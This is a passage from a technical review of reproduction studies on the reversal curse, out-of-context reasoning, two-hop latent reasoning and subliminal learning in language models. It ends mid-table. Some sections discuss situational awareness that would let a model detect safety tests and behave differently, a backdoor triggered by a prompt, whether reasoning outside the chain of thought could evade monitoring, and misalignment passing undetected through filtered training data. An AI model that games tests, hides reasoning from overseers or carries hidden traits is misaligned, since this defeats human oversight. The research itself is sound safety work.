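where the bar means "given". None of them is the probability of A given B, which is what the reversed question calls for. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* worked this out mathematically for very small models. According to Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, the proof shows that training strengthens the weight from A to B without strengthening the one from B to A. The forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse never rises above a random guess. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, which is not true of a pretrained model.

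This explains the result and does nothing to refute it. Nor does it make the failure trivial, because a consistent set of probabilities would have to include the reverse answer. By Bayes' rule,

p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B).

Suppose there are 100 equally common names, each with its own description, and a model always gives the right description for a name. If A is a name and B is its description, then p(B | A) is 1 and p(A) and p(B) are both 1/100, so p(A | B) is also 1 by Bayes' rule. The model should therefore be able to answer every reversed question, but nothing in training makes its separate predictions consistent. *The Factorization Curse* defines the problem as a failure to learn the same joint distribution when it is factorized in different orders.

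The explanation also has a gap, because a model could in principle learn a general rule from facts it sees in both directions and apply it to the rest. The 30 two-way facts in the original experiment may have been too few for that. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small model on 20,000 artificial facts, showing it 19,800 in both directions and only 200 in one. With ordinary next-token training, its accuracy on the missing directions was still close to zero.

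### When the answer is already in the prompt

The reversal curse almost disappears if the fact is in the prompt. People often raise this as an objection, but the original paper reported it. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 models three worked examples, then gave them a fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, scored between 97% and 100%, as did the larger ones. In *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, jbetker (2023) concluded that the curse is a feature of how models look up knowledge and does not show an inability to reason.

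Multiple-choice questions are a less clear case because the prompt contains the right answer without marking it. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then compared their accuracy on multiple-choice and open questions. The table shows percentage accuracy for two 70-billion-parameter models.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Llama 2, open | Llama 2, multiple choice | Llama 3, open | Llama 3, multiple choice |
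|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 80.4 | 61.8 | 94.8 | 76.0 |
| Name first | Name | 0.0 | 66.1 | 3.3 | 65.7 |
| Description first | Description | 2.4 | 25.5 | 5.5 | 24.1 |
| Description first | Name | 97.5 | 27.0 | 95.8 | 26.7 |

The result in the second row is compatible with the reversal curse, though it looks like a refutation. Llama 2 never produced the right name unaided, but it picked the name out of a list two times in three. Given a list, a model can start from each name, recall the description in the order it learned, and see which one matches, without ever having to go from description to name.

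The bottom row fits this reading. Those facts had the description first, and both models gave the name almost perfectly when asked an open question, but they did little better than chance when they had to choose it from a list. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* calls this a thinking bias, meaning that the models seem to start from the name whenever the prompt contains one, even if they learned the fact with the description first. Seven smaller models showed the same pattern, scoring 46% to 77% on name-first facts and 23% to 29% on description-first facts.

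*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 newer models on real facts and found that all but one recalled fewer answers to reverse questions than to direct ones. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The paper concludes that models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. The results support a failure of recall, but they don't establish that the association exists in both directions, because a model could have recognised the answer by working forwards from each option.

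### Teaching the reverse direction

If a model needs practice at predicting A from B, the obvious remedy is to train it on examples in that order. The slides for *Physics of Language Models* suggest rewriting facts in reverse order before pretraining, or letting the model look them up. They also note that GPT-4 can search backwards through the Bible by reasoning in steps, because chapter and verse numbers appear both before and after the text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that exposure to both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. It attributes the failure to word order rather than to difficulty understanding that, say, "parent of" is the inverse of "child of".

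Another approach changes the training task instead of the data. In masked language modelling, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Masked fine-tuning adapts this to an ordinary left-to-right model, which is shown a sentence with gaps and then has to predict the complete sentence. When A is missing, the model has to predict it after seeing B. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured the percentage accuracy of both methods on reversed questions.

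| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| The original invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the first method used BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters, and the second used Gemma-3 4B, so the difference between the columns doesn't reflect the methods alone. The last column shows that the benefit vanished entirely if the training never hid A. These methods work by having the model practice the reverse prediction, so it still hasn't inferred that prediction from the forward one.

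The researchers then checked the activations for signs that the model stores a fact once and reads it both ways. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not tell the change from one to the other apart from the change between some unrelated or loosely related facts. The researchers concluded that the model stores a fact and its reverse as two entries. Their two analyses gave conflicting results on which method groups facts more strongly by person, and they acknowledged that their test would have missed a non-linear link between the entries.

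*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that left-to-right training does not always prevent a model from reversing the facts it learns. The researchers changed only the fine-tuning data for an ordinary pretrained model with a billion parameters. The model answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone.

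### Why diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden positions in any order, show the reversal curse much less. In Jeon and colleagues' smallest test, one-layer models were trained on pairs of letters in one order only. The diffusion model then got 34% to 56% of reversed queries right, depending on sequence length, while an ordinary model got 0% at every length. Both scored at least 97%, after rounding, in the trained direction.

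The usual explanation, that masking trains the model in both directions, is not quite sufficient. Hiding the first word of "Power is Knowledge" teaches the model to fill the gap in "___ is Knowledge". The reversed query, "Knowledge is ___", never appeared in training, so some other mechanism must transfer what the model learned at one position to the other.

In a one-layer model, the support that the word B gives to the answer A is

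α × Y,

where Y is how strongly B points to A and α is how much attention the empty position pays to B. With the usual ways of encoding position in current models, Y is the same wherever B stands, and only α changes. Suppose that training raises Y to 4. If α is 0.6 in the trained order, A gets 2.4 units of support. If α is 0.3 in the reverse order, A still gets 1.2, without any training on that order.

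Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing how the model encodes position. For sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with learned absolute positions, which make Y depend on where B stands. It was 43.1% with RoPE, a common method, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which preserves the link between forward and reverse attention most closely. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in tiny models. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, forward-only training on the parent and child data also made the correct reverse answer steadily more likely, though it stayed less likely than the forward one. The theory doesn't explain how a model learns which relations may be reversed, or when it might reverse one it shouldn't.

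### The curse as a binding problem

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer a different explanation of the curse in ordinary models. They trained standard left-to-right transformers on many facts in both directions and others in just one. When each person was a single symbol with its own learned vector, the models could supply the missing directions. Their mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 when the model ranks the right answer first and ½ when it ranks it second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. These are the best scores from any point in training, so they are somewhat inflated. When each person instead had a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0%.

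The relation had not changed, so the models' trouble must have come from the names. Wang and Sun propose two causes. The first is that a transformer represents a person differently when it reads about them as the subject than when it predicts them as the answer, and fails to bind the two representations together. The second is that people with similar names share parts of the network, so learning about one disturbs what the model has learned about another.

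To test the first idea, they built a model that predicts an internal representation of the next person rather than the tokens of the name. It learned to reverse facts, but did worse as it got deeper or as more people shared a name. Adding a memory layer that keeps different people separate improved its performance considerably, but adding that layer to a standard model didn't help. This is what we would expect if the two proposed causes were right. They acknowledge that the remedy isn't ready for real text, because it relies on knowing where each name ends and on each person having exactly one name.

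The argument from next-token training explains why models get no direct practice at the reverse question, since they predict text from left to right. It doesn't explain why they fail to make up for this by learning a general rule, which poor binding would explain.

### One order in training, or symmetry in general

The narrow finding has reproduced very well. With ordinary training on one order, accuracy on reversed open questions was 0% to 3% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models when the name came first, and near zero in Gemma-3 4B and in the billion-parameter model from Ma and colleagues. The 2026 tests of this kind all used small models.

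The evidence for larger commercial models is indirect. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, recalled 82.9% of answers to direct questions and 74% to reverse ones. These were real facts that the training data may have contained in both orders, so the modest gap does not show that GPT-5 has learned to reverse a fact it saw in only one order.

The broad reading, that language models cannot infer a symmetric relation, was wrong from the start. The abstract that the researchers first circulated encouraged it by describing "a basic failure of logical deduction". That was an overclaim given what they knew at the time, because the same paper reported that models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. They corrected it by dropping the phrase from the later abstract, and the introduction calls the comparison with logical deduction "a simplification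 of the full picture".

Other left-to-right models have since learned to reverse facts when each entity was a single symbol or when the training data changed, so the broad reading isn't true of everything such models learn in training. In practice, the problem is limited to recall. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a company's records, each written in one order, can expect it to miss questions that ask for the facts in the reverse order unless the records are also in the prompt.

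## Repeating and explaining out-of-context reasoning

Berglund and colleagues noticed the reversal curse, in which facts from fine-tuning fail to carry over to a closely related question, while they were working on *Taken out of context*. That paper studied out-of-context reasoning, in which such facts carry over further than the researchers expected.

That project was meant to give early warning of situational awareness, which is a model's awareness that it is a model and its ability to recognise whether it is being tested or deployed. A situationally aware model could recall published descriptions of a safety test, recognise the test on first encountering it, and behave differently once the test was over. To do so, it would have to act on training documents that the prompt doesn't mention, an ability researchers can measure separately.

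### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of whatever country the user names. Quokka answers everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. Of the other three, one gives antonyms, one picks out names and one judges sentiment. Each test prompt contains a chatbot's name and a question, and the model passes if it responds as that chatbot's description says.

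The first attempt failed. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description, then asked it 100 questions per chatbot. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking of one task.

They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. They also added examples of three other chatbots following their descriptions, to teach the model that descriptions predict behaviour. Without paraphrases, these examples didn't raise accuracy above the baseline. Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. Even the smallest models could learn to recall a description when asked, but they were much worse at acting on it.

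In the two-hop version, the prompt mentions only the company, Latent, so the model has to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had the best average, 9%.

These averages can hide success on individual tasks, because a model that did one task perfectly and failed the other six would score 14%. In the two-hop test, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German when given one particular prompt, and the researchers argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. Even so, the abstract's statement that models "succeed" is generous for scores of 17% and 9%, though it includes a caveat about the training set-up.

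Their last experiment suggests that weak out-of-context reasoning could still matter. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot documents, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The prompt asked for a film review in English, and the reward was

R = s + 10g,

where s measures how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and g is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. A control model had the same training without the Pangolin documents. It learned to write glowing reviews, levelled off at a reward of about 0.95 and never discovered that German paid better. The model that had read about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps and reached a reward of 9.16.

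Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does sometimes. The documents probably led the model to answer in German occasionally, and the reward then made it do so more often. The researchers call this a toy version of the danger. After training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots, so it was no longer following the descriptions.

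Another experiment tested whether models learn which sources to believe. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the training data also showed which outlet was right. When one outlet was right three times out of four, GPT-3 favored its description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. This test only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

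### Facts that no document states

In the chatbot experiments, each fact appears in some training document. In *Connecting the Dots*, no training document states the fact being tested. In its Locations task, a code name such as City 12345 stands for a real city, and the training examples give only its distance and direction from other cities. If one example gives a distance of 344 km from London, the city could be anywhere on a circle around London. A distance of 878 km from Berlin narrows this to two points, and a compass direction is then enough to identify Paris. The model must then name the city or answer further questions about it.

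The Functions task works the same way. The model is given input-output pairs from a function with a meaningless name, such as (1, 5), (4, 14) and (10, 32). It then has to describe the function as 3x + 2, in words or in code.

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a model's own behaviour. The researchers trained models to choose the risky option in various invented scenarios, without labelling it as risky. When asked about themselves, the models could report that they were risk-takers. In a harder variant, the model took risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, a behaviour known as a backdoor, and had to report that it had one.

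### Replacing the fine-tuning with one vector

Models can describe their own habits or work out a city's identity from scattered distances. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the mechanism behind such seemingly sophisticated abilities is often very simple. They did part of this work in MATS, so the fellowships have contributed to both the original results and their scrutiny.

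They ran four tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B: Locations, Functions, the risky choices and the backdoor. They fine-tuned the model with rank-64 LoRA, applied only to the MLPs, in every layer in one version and in a single layer in another.

For risky choices, an addition in one layer between about 20 and 30 did as well on the out-of-context test as additions in every layer. For Functions and Locations, the single-layer addition did far better, as additions in every layer had negligible scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger update overfitted the training examples.

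In Gemma, the more usual form of LoRA failed to reproduce out-of-context reasoning on three of the four tasks (Functions, Locations and the backdoor). The failures on Functions and Locations are consistent with the warning in *Connecting the Dots* that the ability is unreliable. They also mean that the explanation for those two tasks applies to models that were trained in an unusual way. Wang and colleagues focused on the layer that performed best for each task, which probably inflates the single-layer scores.

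They next measured the addition's contribution at each token by subtracting the MLP's output without it from the output with it. They took 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and computed the cosine similarity between contributions for all 780 pairs. For the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all the similarities were close to 1 or −1, so the contributions lay almost along a single line, even though a rank-64 update could have used many different directions.

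This doesn't quite make the contribution constant. Contributions of (2, 1), (4, 2) and (−2, −1) would also pass the test, although the second is twice as long as the first and the third points the other way. The measurement supports a contribution of the form

λ(x)·v,

where v is fixed but its strength λ can change from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained their steering vectors in this form to imitate a prompt.

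Wang and colleagues therefore tested a truly constant vector. They extracted the shared direction from the LoRA update, scaled it to the update's average strength, and added it to the original model. On Functions, this caused out-of-context reasoning in the early layers, but less reliably than the LoRA update did. They then trained vectors from scratch, without LoRA, and these did as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks without a backdoor.

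The vector is constant, but the researchers chose where to add it. For risky choices, they added it only at the last token before the model's answer. For Locations and Functions, they added it only where the code name appeared, so it works much like a definition of a new word. Wang and colleagues propose that the model already represents the concept, whether that is caution or Tokyo, and that training finds a vector that activates it. On their account, the model can then do everything else it already could with the concept, without further training.

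The risky-choice task provides some direct evidence for this. The logit lens shows which words a direction inside a model most promotes. For a model trained to avoid risk, the top ten included "lowering", "cautious" and words for reduction in several languages, but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The directions extracted for the other tasks didn't produce readable words.

Another check was less favourable. If the vector for City 12345 activates the concept of London, it should resemble the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the code name. Wang and colleagues plotted this comparison for the Functions task, and the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity to such differences. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point also produced quite different vectors. Many vectors may lead to the same concept in later layers, much as many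 directions can control refusal, but the experiments don't show this, and the researchers call their hypothesis "fuzzy".

### The backdoor and the missing chatbots

With either LoRA or the single vector, Gemma learned to take risks when the trigger was present and avoid them otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples. But the fine-tuned models were worse than the original at reporting the backdoor. The abstract's claim that the results hold even for backdoors is therefore true of the training task but not of out-of-context reasoning.

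The success on the training task is still surprising, because the vector is the same whether or not the trigger is in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the final token's attention queries so that the token attends to the trigger, when there is one, and picks up information that favours risk. When they restored the original queries at the final token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

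They did not test the invented chatbots, which would be a harder case for their explanation. A vector added at the word "Pangolin" might make the model write German, but the training documents only teach it to predict English sentences about German. The two-hop version is harder still, because no document mentions both Latent and German, so training does not directly teach the model to connect the two.

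### Where the clues come together

A simple mechanism doesn't refute the behavioural claim. *Taken out of context* defines a model as reasoning out of context if a training document influences its answer to a prompt that is related to the document in some non-obvious way. The definition doesn't specify how the influence works, so a vector learned from the documents would count.

The word "reasoning" is harder to defend. In the Locations task, training has to find a vector that makes the model predict many distances and directions correctly, and a vector that makes it treat City 12345 as Paris does this. Training therefore combines the clues as it adjusts the vector to reduce errors. When someone later asks which country the city is in, the model only has to recall a fact about Paris.

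The distinction matters for safety because one worry is that a model could combine scattered facts about its situation while answering, without writing down the steps. A vector that makes a model generally more cautious involves no such reasoning. A better test would require the model to combine two facts while answering the question.

### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran such a test in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. All three had worked on *Taken out of context*, though they mention no fellowship in the new paper's acknowledgements. They first released the paper as *The Two-Hop Curse: LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C*.

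The experiment used 693 pairs of facts about made-up people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The model was then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Hay links the two facts. Because nobody had written about these people before, a model can't have memorised the answer.

For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question with its answer, both with and without a chain of thought, so that models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts in training, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test. Each fact and question had 30 paraphrases.

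Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts, and combined them well when allowed to write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored no better than chance. In the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability of the correct answer, which was about the same as that of an answer taken at random from another question.

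One possible cause was the order in which the facts were stored across the layers. A model runs through its layers once, so it has to look up Russ's wife before it looks up Hay's birthplace. If the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first, the model has already passed that layer by the time it retrieves Hay's name. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half of the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but this made almost no difference. Rewarding the model for representing Hay internally in the middle of the question didn't help either.

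The first version of the paper concluded that general reasoning without written steps "might be fundamentally limited" in current models, and compared this to the reversal curse. If so, overseers could learn a lot by reading a model's chain of thought, because the model would struggle to plan anything complicated outside it.

### One invented fact and one real one

The experiment that changed the conclusion used only one invented fact. Balesni and colleagues taught models, for example, that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The second fact, who created Python, came from the models' original training. Models often answered correctly without writing any reasoning. Balesni and colleagues built on a set-up by Feng and colleagues, who had tested only one type of link, such as a person to a city.

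| Where the two facts come from | Accuracy without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same document with unrelated facts | About 5% |
| Both invented, together in the prompt | Models succeed |
| One invented, one from the original training | About 20% on average |

The revised paper dropped "curse" from its title and says that language models are "undeniably capable" of two-hop reasoning without written steps. It presents the episode as a warning about artificial experiments. Someone who saw only the first row of the table would conclude that models can't combine facts at all. Testing only famous facts could lead to the opposite mistake, because the combined answer may have appeared in the model's training data.

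The researchers had considered this weakness in the first version's limitations section, where they asked whether facts from fine-tuning might behave differently from facts learned in the original training. They dismissed it, arguing that the two are represented similarly and giving the example of the reversal curse, which appears in both. That argument didn't hold for two-hop questions. The narrow result was sound and is still in the paper, but the first title extended it to any two facts a model learns, when the controlled experiments had tested only pairs of invented facts. The researchers had also tested real facts, and models failed completely in just over half of the categories. Memorised answers could have explained the successes in the others.

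In the online discussion of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, one of the researchers said they had expected to find something like the reversal curse. The revised paper recommends against using two-hop questions to judge whether AI agents can be monitored. When a reader objected that simple experiments are still informative, the researcher agreed that they may have "over-updated a bit" after the unexpected results. The researcher told another reader that two-hop reasoning is unreliable, at around 20%, and that the paper was not meant to suggest that it "just works".

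The result in the second row of the table is also less certain than it looks. A reader suggested that a model might only learn which names and cities occur in the same document. The researchers agreed that they should have compared the scores with those from guessing among the names in that document. In an informal re-run, a reader got about 25% with one random seed and took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning. The 5% was an average over three seeds, so results evidently vary a good deal between training runs.

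The failure with two invented facts also seems to conflict with *Taken out of context*, where GPT-3 models appeared to link the company Latent to its chatbot Pangolin, and Pangolin to answering in German. Those links were both invented too. But there were only seven chatbots, each description had 300 paraphrases, and the model could already answer in German. Any of these differences might explain the success, as might a general shift towards German of the kind a single vector could produce.

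### Saying a fact and using it

Balesni and colleagues suggested an explanation in the first version of their paper. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the name "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to that name. The model may represent the name differently in each case, and it can't necessarily use the first representation as the second. The problem disappears with a chain of thought, because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it. Wang and Sun proposed much the same cause for the reversal curse.

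*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also supports this. It measured how much information models can store and found signs that they must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if they use a chain of thought. Facts from the original training may have an advantage because the model has seen them in many contexts. Balesni and colleagues also considered this possibility but said they had no good explanation for the difference.

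*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested the idea by changing the representation directly. These experiments mostly change a fact about a known person. For instance, a model learns that someone is now a citizen of Japan. It can repeat this, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the old country's head of state or just answers "Japan".

Shi recorded the model's activations as it read "Japan" in a neutral sentence. As the fine-tuned model answered the two-hop question, Shi substituted the recorded activations for its own at the end of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 54%. Accuracy never exceeded 20% when Shi substituted activations for the old country or an unrelated one. This is good evidence that the model could still do the second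 step, but that fine-tuning had left the bridge in a form that step couldn't use.

Shi then built the correction into training. Let h be the model's activations at the end of the phrase, and e its activations when it reads "Japan". An extra term penalises the distance between them,

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

and another keeps the model's activations for other people's countries where they were. On 213 questions where the new fact was the bridge, this raised accuracy in Qwen from 30% with ordinary fine-tuning to 71%. The unmodified model scored 54% on the same questions with the original facts.

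Shi also re-ran the experiment that had changed Balesni and colleagues' minds, using their training conversations, prompts and scoring. Its 1,380 questions each combine an invented fact about a person with a real fact. The last row shows how often each model knew the real fact when the question named the bridge, which limits how well any method could do.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
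|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Best of the two earlier attempts to supervise the bridge | 22% | 20% |
| Shi's method | 49% | 41% |
| Second fact alone | 67% | 66% |

The figures for ordinary fine-tuning are close to the original average of about 20%, so this independent reproduction succeeded. Shi describes 17% as the curse, while Balesni and colleagues treat a similar score as proof that models can combine facts. Both descriptions fit, because Llama gets about a quarter of the way to the best possible score, which shows that the ability exists but is far too weak to rely on.

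The better scores for Shi's method come from Shi's own tests and need to be checked independently. The method also requires a bridge the model has already learned, because it copies how the model processes the bridge's name. A model has no established way to process "Hay", so these results don't address the original failure with two invented facts.

Other work suggests that this failure also depends on the training data. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models combine facts reliably when the second fact resembles those used as second steps in training, and always fail when it does not. When models fail, their lower layers still represent the bridge correctly, but their upper layers have mostly learned to turn it straight into an output. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added a simple task to the training data: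 mapping each bridge to itself. In synthetic settings, this was enough for models to combine facts that they had previously failed to combine. Balesni and colleagues' 693 invented couples would be a good dataset for testing this on a full-size chat model.

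## Repeating subliminal learning with other models, traits and prompts

Subliminal learning is stranger than out-of-context reasoning because the researchers who made the training data could find no sign in it of the trait the model learned. In the out-of-context reasoning experiments, a patient reader could have worked out from the data what the model was meant to learn. Cloud and colleagues announced the subliminal learning result in July 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. Other groups have since changed the model, trait, training data and prompt, and all four affect the result.

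### The original experiments

Cloud and colleagues compared the student trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers with two controls. One was the base model before any training on numbers, to measure how often it already named owls. The other was a student trained on numbers from a teacher without a system prompt, to test whether training on numbers changes the answer even when the teacher hasn't been told to love owls.

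*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the journal version, reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) cites a gain of 48 percentage points for owls alone. The two gaps are nearly identical, so the press release may have applied the owl figure to every animal and tree.

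A favourite animal is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, which had learned to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions that showed no misalignment, but this student also became misaligned. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned. Preferences also passed to students through computer code.

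The researchers also checked whether their filters had missed traces of the trait in the data. They asked language models to find it, both by classifying the data and by learning from examples in a prompt, and neither method worked reliably. They also read many examples themselves and saw no sign of it. The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, which would be odd if the numbers contained a message that any model could read.

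The results were much weaker on open-weight models. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the original experiments on Qwen2.5 7B found the effect only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the traits they tested were simple and that they did not know how the data carried those traits.

The main claims stayed the same between the first release and the journal version. The 2025 summary said the effect "only occurs when the teacher and student share the same base model", but the same post reported the effect between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers thought probably came from the same starting point. The abstract of the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, covers this case with the wording "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". The 2025 post also warned that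 filtering might be insufficient "even in principle". The journal abstract omits that phrase and recommends checking where models and data come from.

### The Zurich reproduction

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) report in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that nobody can now rerun the main experiments, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning they used. The three University of Zurich researchers instead ran the published code on three downloadable models: Qwen2.5 7B, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Ministral 8B.

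The researchers used ten animals: dog, dragon, dragonfly, eagle, elephant, lion, panda, phoenix, tiger and wolf. Each teacher generated 30,000 replies. After filtering, they kept 10,000 and trained five students on that set. Each student then answered 50 versions of the question about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

In Qwen, the overall pattern matched the original, with slightly larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes. But students of the elephant, dog and tiger teachers named their teacher's animal less often than the control students did.

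Van der Weijden and colleagues left out one of the original comparisons, in which students learn from teachers that love other animals. They explain that its results were close to zero for nearly every animal in the original chart. Without that comparison, they can't tell from their own data whether numbers from a panda-loving teacher promote pandas in particular.

Training on the numbers also made Qwen less likely to name an animal when asked. About 99% of its replies simply named an animal, as the question asked, before training, compared with about 50% among students of the animal-loving teachers. Most of the other replies were neither a clear answer nor a refusal, and some expressed the preference in a form the question had not asked for.

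The researchers then tried actors and politicians. For each group, they chose two people whom the models named often, two sometimes and two rarely, from North America, Europe and Asia. Preferences for politicians seemed to transfer more strongly than preferences for animals. Actors also scored higher than animals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

They also replaced the numbers with chess. The teacher was given the opening moves of a game and continued it for up to ten more. This is closer to ordinary distillation, where the student is supposed to learn a skill. The effect still appeared but was generally weaker than with numbers, especially in Qwen. The filter checked that the moves were in standard notation but not that they were legal, and few continuations contained only legal moves, so errors in the data may have weakened the effect.

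The researchers also repeated the animal experiment in Qwen with one- and two-digit numbers instead of three-digit ones. The effect grew as the numbers got shorter, for every animal except the panda. This went against their expectation that shorter numbers would leave less room for a hidden signal. They suggest that the signal becomes more concentrated when the teacher has fewer different tokens to choose from.

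### Why a relative measure can mislead

The finding about politicians depends on the measure. Van der Weijden and colleagues compared each student with its control using the log-odds ratio,

ln [ (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) ÷ (p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ],

where p₁ is how often the student names the target and p₀ is how often the control does. Their example is Donald Trump. Qwen's control student named him in about 0.06% of answers, and the student of the Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. The odds are 0.0006 ÷ 0.9994, or about 0.0006, for the control and 0.78 ÷ 0.22, or about 3.5, for the student. The second figure is about 5,900 times the first, and the natural logarithm of 5,900 is 8.7. (The paper gives 8.6, presumably from unrounded rates.)

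That change is enormous by any measure. The trouble comes in comparing it with others. The last two rows of this table are invented.

| Control student | Trained student | Change in percentage points | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 78% | 77.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.06% | 1% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 75% | 35.0 | 1.5 |

A politician whom the model now names in 1% of answers scores almost twice as high as an animal whose rate rose from 40% to 75%. The researchers deliberately included politicians whom the models rarely named, so low starting rates may explain part of the lead over animals. They acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on the starting rate.

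Another weakness of the confidence intervals is that they cover differences between training runs but not between datasets, because all five students of a given teacher learned from the same 10,000 replies. Nief and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the dataset matters much more than the training run. A different set of 10,000 replies from the same elephant teacher might have made its students name elephants more often.

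### Models that hardly respond

Ministral barely changed for any trait, whether the data consisted of numbers or chess moves. Van der Weijden and colleagues take this as a sign that developers may be able to avoid the problem. They may be right, but they trained all three models with identical settings, and other settings might have produced an effect in Ministral. Nief and colleagues varied one important setting, the LoRA rank, in Llama 3.1 8B and still found almost no effect for cats, eagles or wolves.

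Both groups counted the answers that models gave, which can miss small changes in probability. If training raises the probability of "eagle" from 0.01% to 0.1%, the model will still almost never say it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) instead measured how much training changed the probability of each possible answer. They tested five models, including the same version of Llama and an older Mistral model. In all five, training on a teacher's numbers raised the probabilities of traits related to the teacher's own more than those of unrelated traits.

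Llama therefore learns something from the numbers, even if this rarely shows in its output. Zhao and Zhong did not test Ministral, so nobody knows whether it does too. For now, the Zurich result is weak evidence that any model is immune.

### The prompt in training and testing

The effect also depends on text unrelated to animals. Qwen's default system prompt describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. In the original experiments, this prompt was present while the student learned from the numbers. Nief and colleagues tried other prompts during training, testing or both.

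The table shows the percentage of answers in which Qwen2.5 7B named the teacher's favourite animal. Each figure is an average over six datasets, all using the original LoRA rank.

| Animal | Before training | Qwen prompt in training and test | Qwen prompt in training, empty in test | Qwen prompt in training, ChatGPT prompt in test | ChatGPT prompt in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
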